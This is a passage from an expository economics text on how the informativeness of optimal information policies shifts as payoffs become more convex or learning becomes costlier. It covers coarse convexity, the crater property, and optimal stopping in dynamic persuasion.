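| 1 | {0.2, 0.8} | 0 | 0.625 |
| 4 | {0.2, 0.8} | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 6.25 | no information | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 9 | no information | 0.467 | 0.1 |
| 100/9 | no information | 0.5 | 0 |

Learning stops only when k reaches 100/9, twice the cost at which it stops on the chain. Someone facing a high cost prefers a signal that rarely brings good news, because such a signal seldom moves beliefs far from the prior. The chain gives the right direction of change, but on it learning stops suddenly instead of declining gradually.

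The gradual move inward is general. Suppose that a strictly concave function h is added to any payoff g. When the unit cost rises from k to k′, for instance, h is −(k′ − k)κ, which is strictly concave if κ is strictly convex. Let ℓ be the supporting line for g at the prior, and let m be the supporting line for g + h. Define

D(p) = m(p) − ℓ(p) − h(p).

D is strictly convex, because it is a straight line minus a strictly concave function.

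- At any posterior of an old best policy, ℓ equals g, so D = m − (g + h), which is at least 0.
- At any posterior of a new best policy, m equals g + h, so D = g − ℓ, which is at most 0.

By strict convexity, D is negative everywhere strictly between two new posteriors, so no old posterior can lie there. The new posteriors lie on either side of the prior unless the new policy provides no information, so the old posteriors must be at least as far out on both sides. If the old policy provided no information, neither does the new one, because otherwise the prior would be an old posterior strictly between two new ones.

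So every policy that is best after the change is less informative than every policy that was best before. This is the counterpart of the result for strictly decreasing differences with one choice variable. The proof needs no assumption about the shape of g. Curello and Sinander prove a more general version for two states, in which the payoff can become more convex in a looser sense and sets of best policies move in the weak set order.

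### More than two states

Suppose the state is a number, such as the level of demand, and the payoff depends only on its expected value after the signal, the posterior mean. In *Not Strassen's Theorem*, Sinander (2026) proves that a signal can produce a given distribution of posterior means if and only if that distribution is a mean-preserving contraction of the prior, meaning that it has the same average and is no more dispersed. Sinander warns against attributing this result to Strassen's 1965 theorem, which lets us choose the state variable along with the signal, whereas in an economic model the state is given.

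With more than two states, the limit on dispersion makes the posteriors depend on one another. Suppose the state is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. A decision-maker earns 1 if the posterior mean is 0.5 or 2.5, 0.9 if the posterior mean is 2, and nothing otherwise. The best policy reveals only whether the state is at least 2. The posterior mean is then 0.5 or 2.5, so the payoff is always 1.

Now the decision-maker can also choose whether to take on a project that earns 2 − 4m when the posterior mean is m. This option adds max(0, 2 − 4m) to the payoff, and because that function is convex, it makes information more valuable. The best policy now reveals only whether the state is 0. The payoff is 2 if the state is 0 and 0.9 otherwise, which averages 1.175, while the old policy still earns 1.

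The new policy reveals whether the state is 0 but no longer whether it is at least 2, so it is not more informative than the old one. Under the old policy, state 1 shared a signal with state 0. Once the decision-maker wants to identify state 0, state 1 must either have its own signal, which earns nothing, or share one with states 2 and 3, which lowers the posterior mean after that signal from 2.5 to 2. This can't happen with two states, because the only constraint on the two posteriors is that they average to the prior.

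The new policy isn't less informative than the old one either, and Curello and Sinander's first theorem gives a condition that guarantees this. Let u and v be the payoffs before and after the change, as functions of the posterior mean. Curello and Sinander call v "coarsely more convex" than u if the following holds for any two means x and y. If the chord of u between x and y is nowhere below u, then the chord of v between x and y is nowhere below v, and it is strictly above v wherever the chord of u is strictly above u. This condition holds if v is the sum of u and a convex function, or a strictly increasing, convex transformation of u.

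The theorem is that the best policies never become strictly less informative, whatever the prior, if and only if v is coarsely more convex than u. To prove sufficiency, we compare a policy that is best under u with a less informative one. We can turn the less informative policy into the best one by spreading out each of its posterior means, and split each of these spreads into spreads onto two points. By coarse convexity, a spread onto two points is better under v if it is better under u. Averaging over these spreads shows that the payoffs of whole policies are ordered by interval dominance, which rules out a strict fall.

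### The crater property

To conclude that the new policy is more informative, we need a condition on the shape of u. Curello and Sinander's condition, the crater property, applies to any stretch where u is concave, then convex, then concave, like two hills with a valley between them. It holds if a tangent to u on one hill and a tangent on the other always meet at or below the graph of u. They describe this loosely as requiring every valley to be wide and shallow with steep walls, like a crater.

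For smooth payoffs without straight segments, the crater property of u is necessary and sufficient for every coarsely more convex payoff to lead to more informative policies in the weak set order, whatever the prior. The property fails if a single line can touch both hills and pass over the valley between them. The payoff with equal peaks at 0.5 and 2.5 isn't smooth, but such a line exists for it too. The property holds if u never has a valley between two hills, for example if it is convex and then concave, or convex, then concave, then convex.

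The condition applies to the less convex of the two payoffs, so when information becomes more expensive, we check the payoff after the increase. Curello and Sinander show that if we know only the shape of the more convex payoff, we can predict the direction for every less convex payoff and every prior only when the more convex payoff is concave throughout or convex throughout.

One application is a model of quality ratings by Andriy Zapechelnyuk. A regulator designs a rating, and a producer with private information about its costs chooses quality and price. The regulator's problem is equivalent to a persuasion problem in which the payoff depends on the distribution of producers' efficiency. If that distribution has a single peak, the payoff has the crater property, and the best rating becomes more informative when quality becomes more expensive to produce. This conclusion relies on specific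 assumptions about buyers' tastes and producers' costs.

Curello and Sinander also show that if the payoff depends on more than one moment of the posterior, such as its mean and variance, we can predict more information for every prior only when the payoff is concave or convex. This includes problems with three states in which the payoff can depend on the whole posterior. The two-line proof fails there because beliefs no longer lie on a line, so the old posteriors can all lie outside the region between the new ones without surrounding it. Among priors that spread smoothly over the whole range, no change from one to another leads to more information for every payoff.

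The difficulty comes from the upper limit on dispersion. In some models of auctions and monopoly pricing, the decision-maker instead chooses among distributions at least as dispersed as a given one. A coarsely more convex payoff then always leads to a more dispersed choice, with no condition on shape.

### What this means for costly learning

When learning is costly, a person's payoff is w − c, where the convex function w is the value of the decision at each posterior mean and the convex function c is the cost of learning. Subtracting a convex function from c makes information less costly, and adding one to w makes it more valuable. Either change makes w − c coarsely more convex. By the first theorem, the person then never learns strictly less, and with two states learns more.

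Curello and Sinander expect that results about learning more "will prove elusive" when there are more states. The crater property depends on how the curvature of w compares with that of c at each point, which economists rarely know. Knowing that w and c are convex doesn't help, because the difference of two convex functions can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. We could, for instance, replace the isolated payoffs in the four-state example with narrow, continuous peaks, and then approximate the result by some w − c. So some learner, given a second decision, stops finding out whether the state is at least 2.

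Simple exceptions exist. If the cost is proportional to the distance between the posterior mean and the prior mean, w − c is convex on both sides of the prior mean, so it has no valley between two hills. But this cost function is special. In general, economists who want a firm prediction for many states must restrict the policies, as Ozbek does, or accept the weaker conclusion that the person does not learn strictly less.

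### Persuasion in real time

When evidence takes time to arrive, the choice can be a rule for when to stop. Urgun and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, study a sender who watches noisy evidence about a state that is either high or low, and decides what to show a receiver and when to stop. The receiver takes the action the sender wants if the posterior has reached a threshold. The sender's payoff is 1 if the receiver takes that action and 0 otherwise, minus a cost that is increasing and convex in the time taken.

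The main result is that the sender can do no better than to show all the evidence and choose only when to stop. The result requires that, by any date, the receiver's beliefs have moved no further in total than they would have if the receiver had seen everything. Without this condition, the sender could collect evidence in silence, reduce it to a one-word summary that pools strong and moderate evidence, and release the summary quickly. Urgun and Whitmeyer construct an example in which the sender does better this way than under any fully transparent rule.

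If the sender shows everything, the average time taken depends only on the distribution of final posteriors. It equals

(2/s²) × (average of Ψ at the final posterior − Ψ at the prior), where Ψ(p) = (2p − 1) ln(p/(1 − p))

and s measures how strong the evidence is relative to the noise. With a prior of ½ and s = 1, stopping at 0.2 or 0.8 takes 1.66 units of time on average, and stopping at 0.3 or 0.8 takes 1.07. If each unit of time costs the same amount, delay is therefore a cost of the form k times a convex function of the posterior. Ψ is strictly convex, so by the two-line proof a higher cost per unit of time moves the final posteriors inward.

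If the cost is strictly convex in time, the average time no longer determines the expected cost, because a rule that sometimes takes very long has a higher expected cost than a steadier one with the same average. In this case, Urgun and Whitmeyer compare stopping rules directly, ranking one rule higher than another if it never stops earlier, whatever evidence arrives. The join of two rules stops when the later one does, and the meet when the earlier one does.

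The strong set order works well here, even though it is awkward for sets of posterior distributions. The sender needs to consider only rules that stop no later than when the posterior reaches the threshold, since waiting longer only adds cost. For any history of evidence, the join and meet of two rules stop at the same two dates as the rules themselves, so the two pairs have the same total payoff. The sender's payoff is therefore supermodular, with equality. If a new cost function makes every additional delay at least as expensive as before, the payoff also has decreasing differences, because the extra cost is larger under a rule that stops later. By Topkis's theorem, the set of best stopping rules moves earlier in the strong set order. The earliest and latest best rules both move earlier, and the chance of persuading the receiver falls under both.

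Stronger evidence has the opposite effect. If we measure time by how much information has arrived, a higher s moves the best stopping rules later and makes persuasion more likely. In calendar time, when each day costs the same, stronger evidence can make the sender wait longer or less long. The sender stops at once if the evidence is very weak, waits if it is somewhat stronger, and needs only a short wait if it is very strong.
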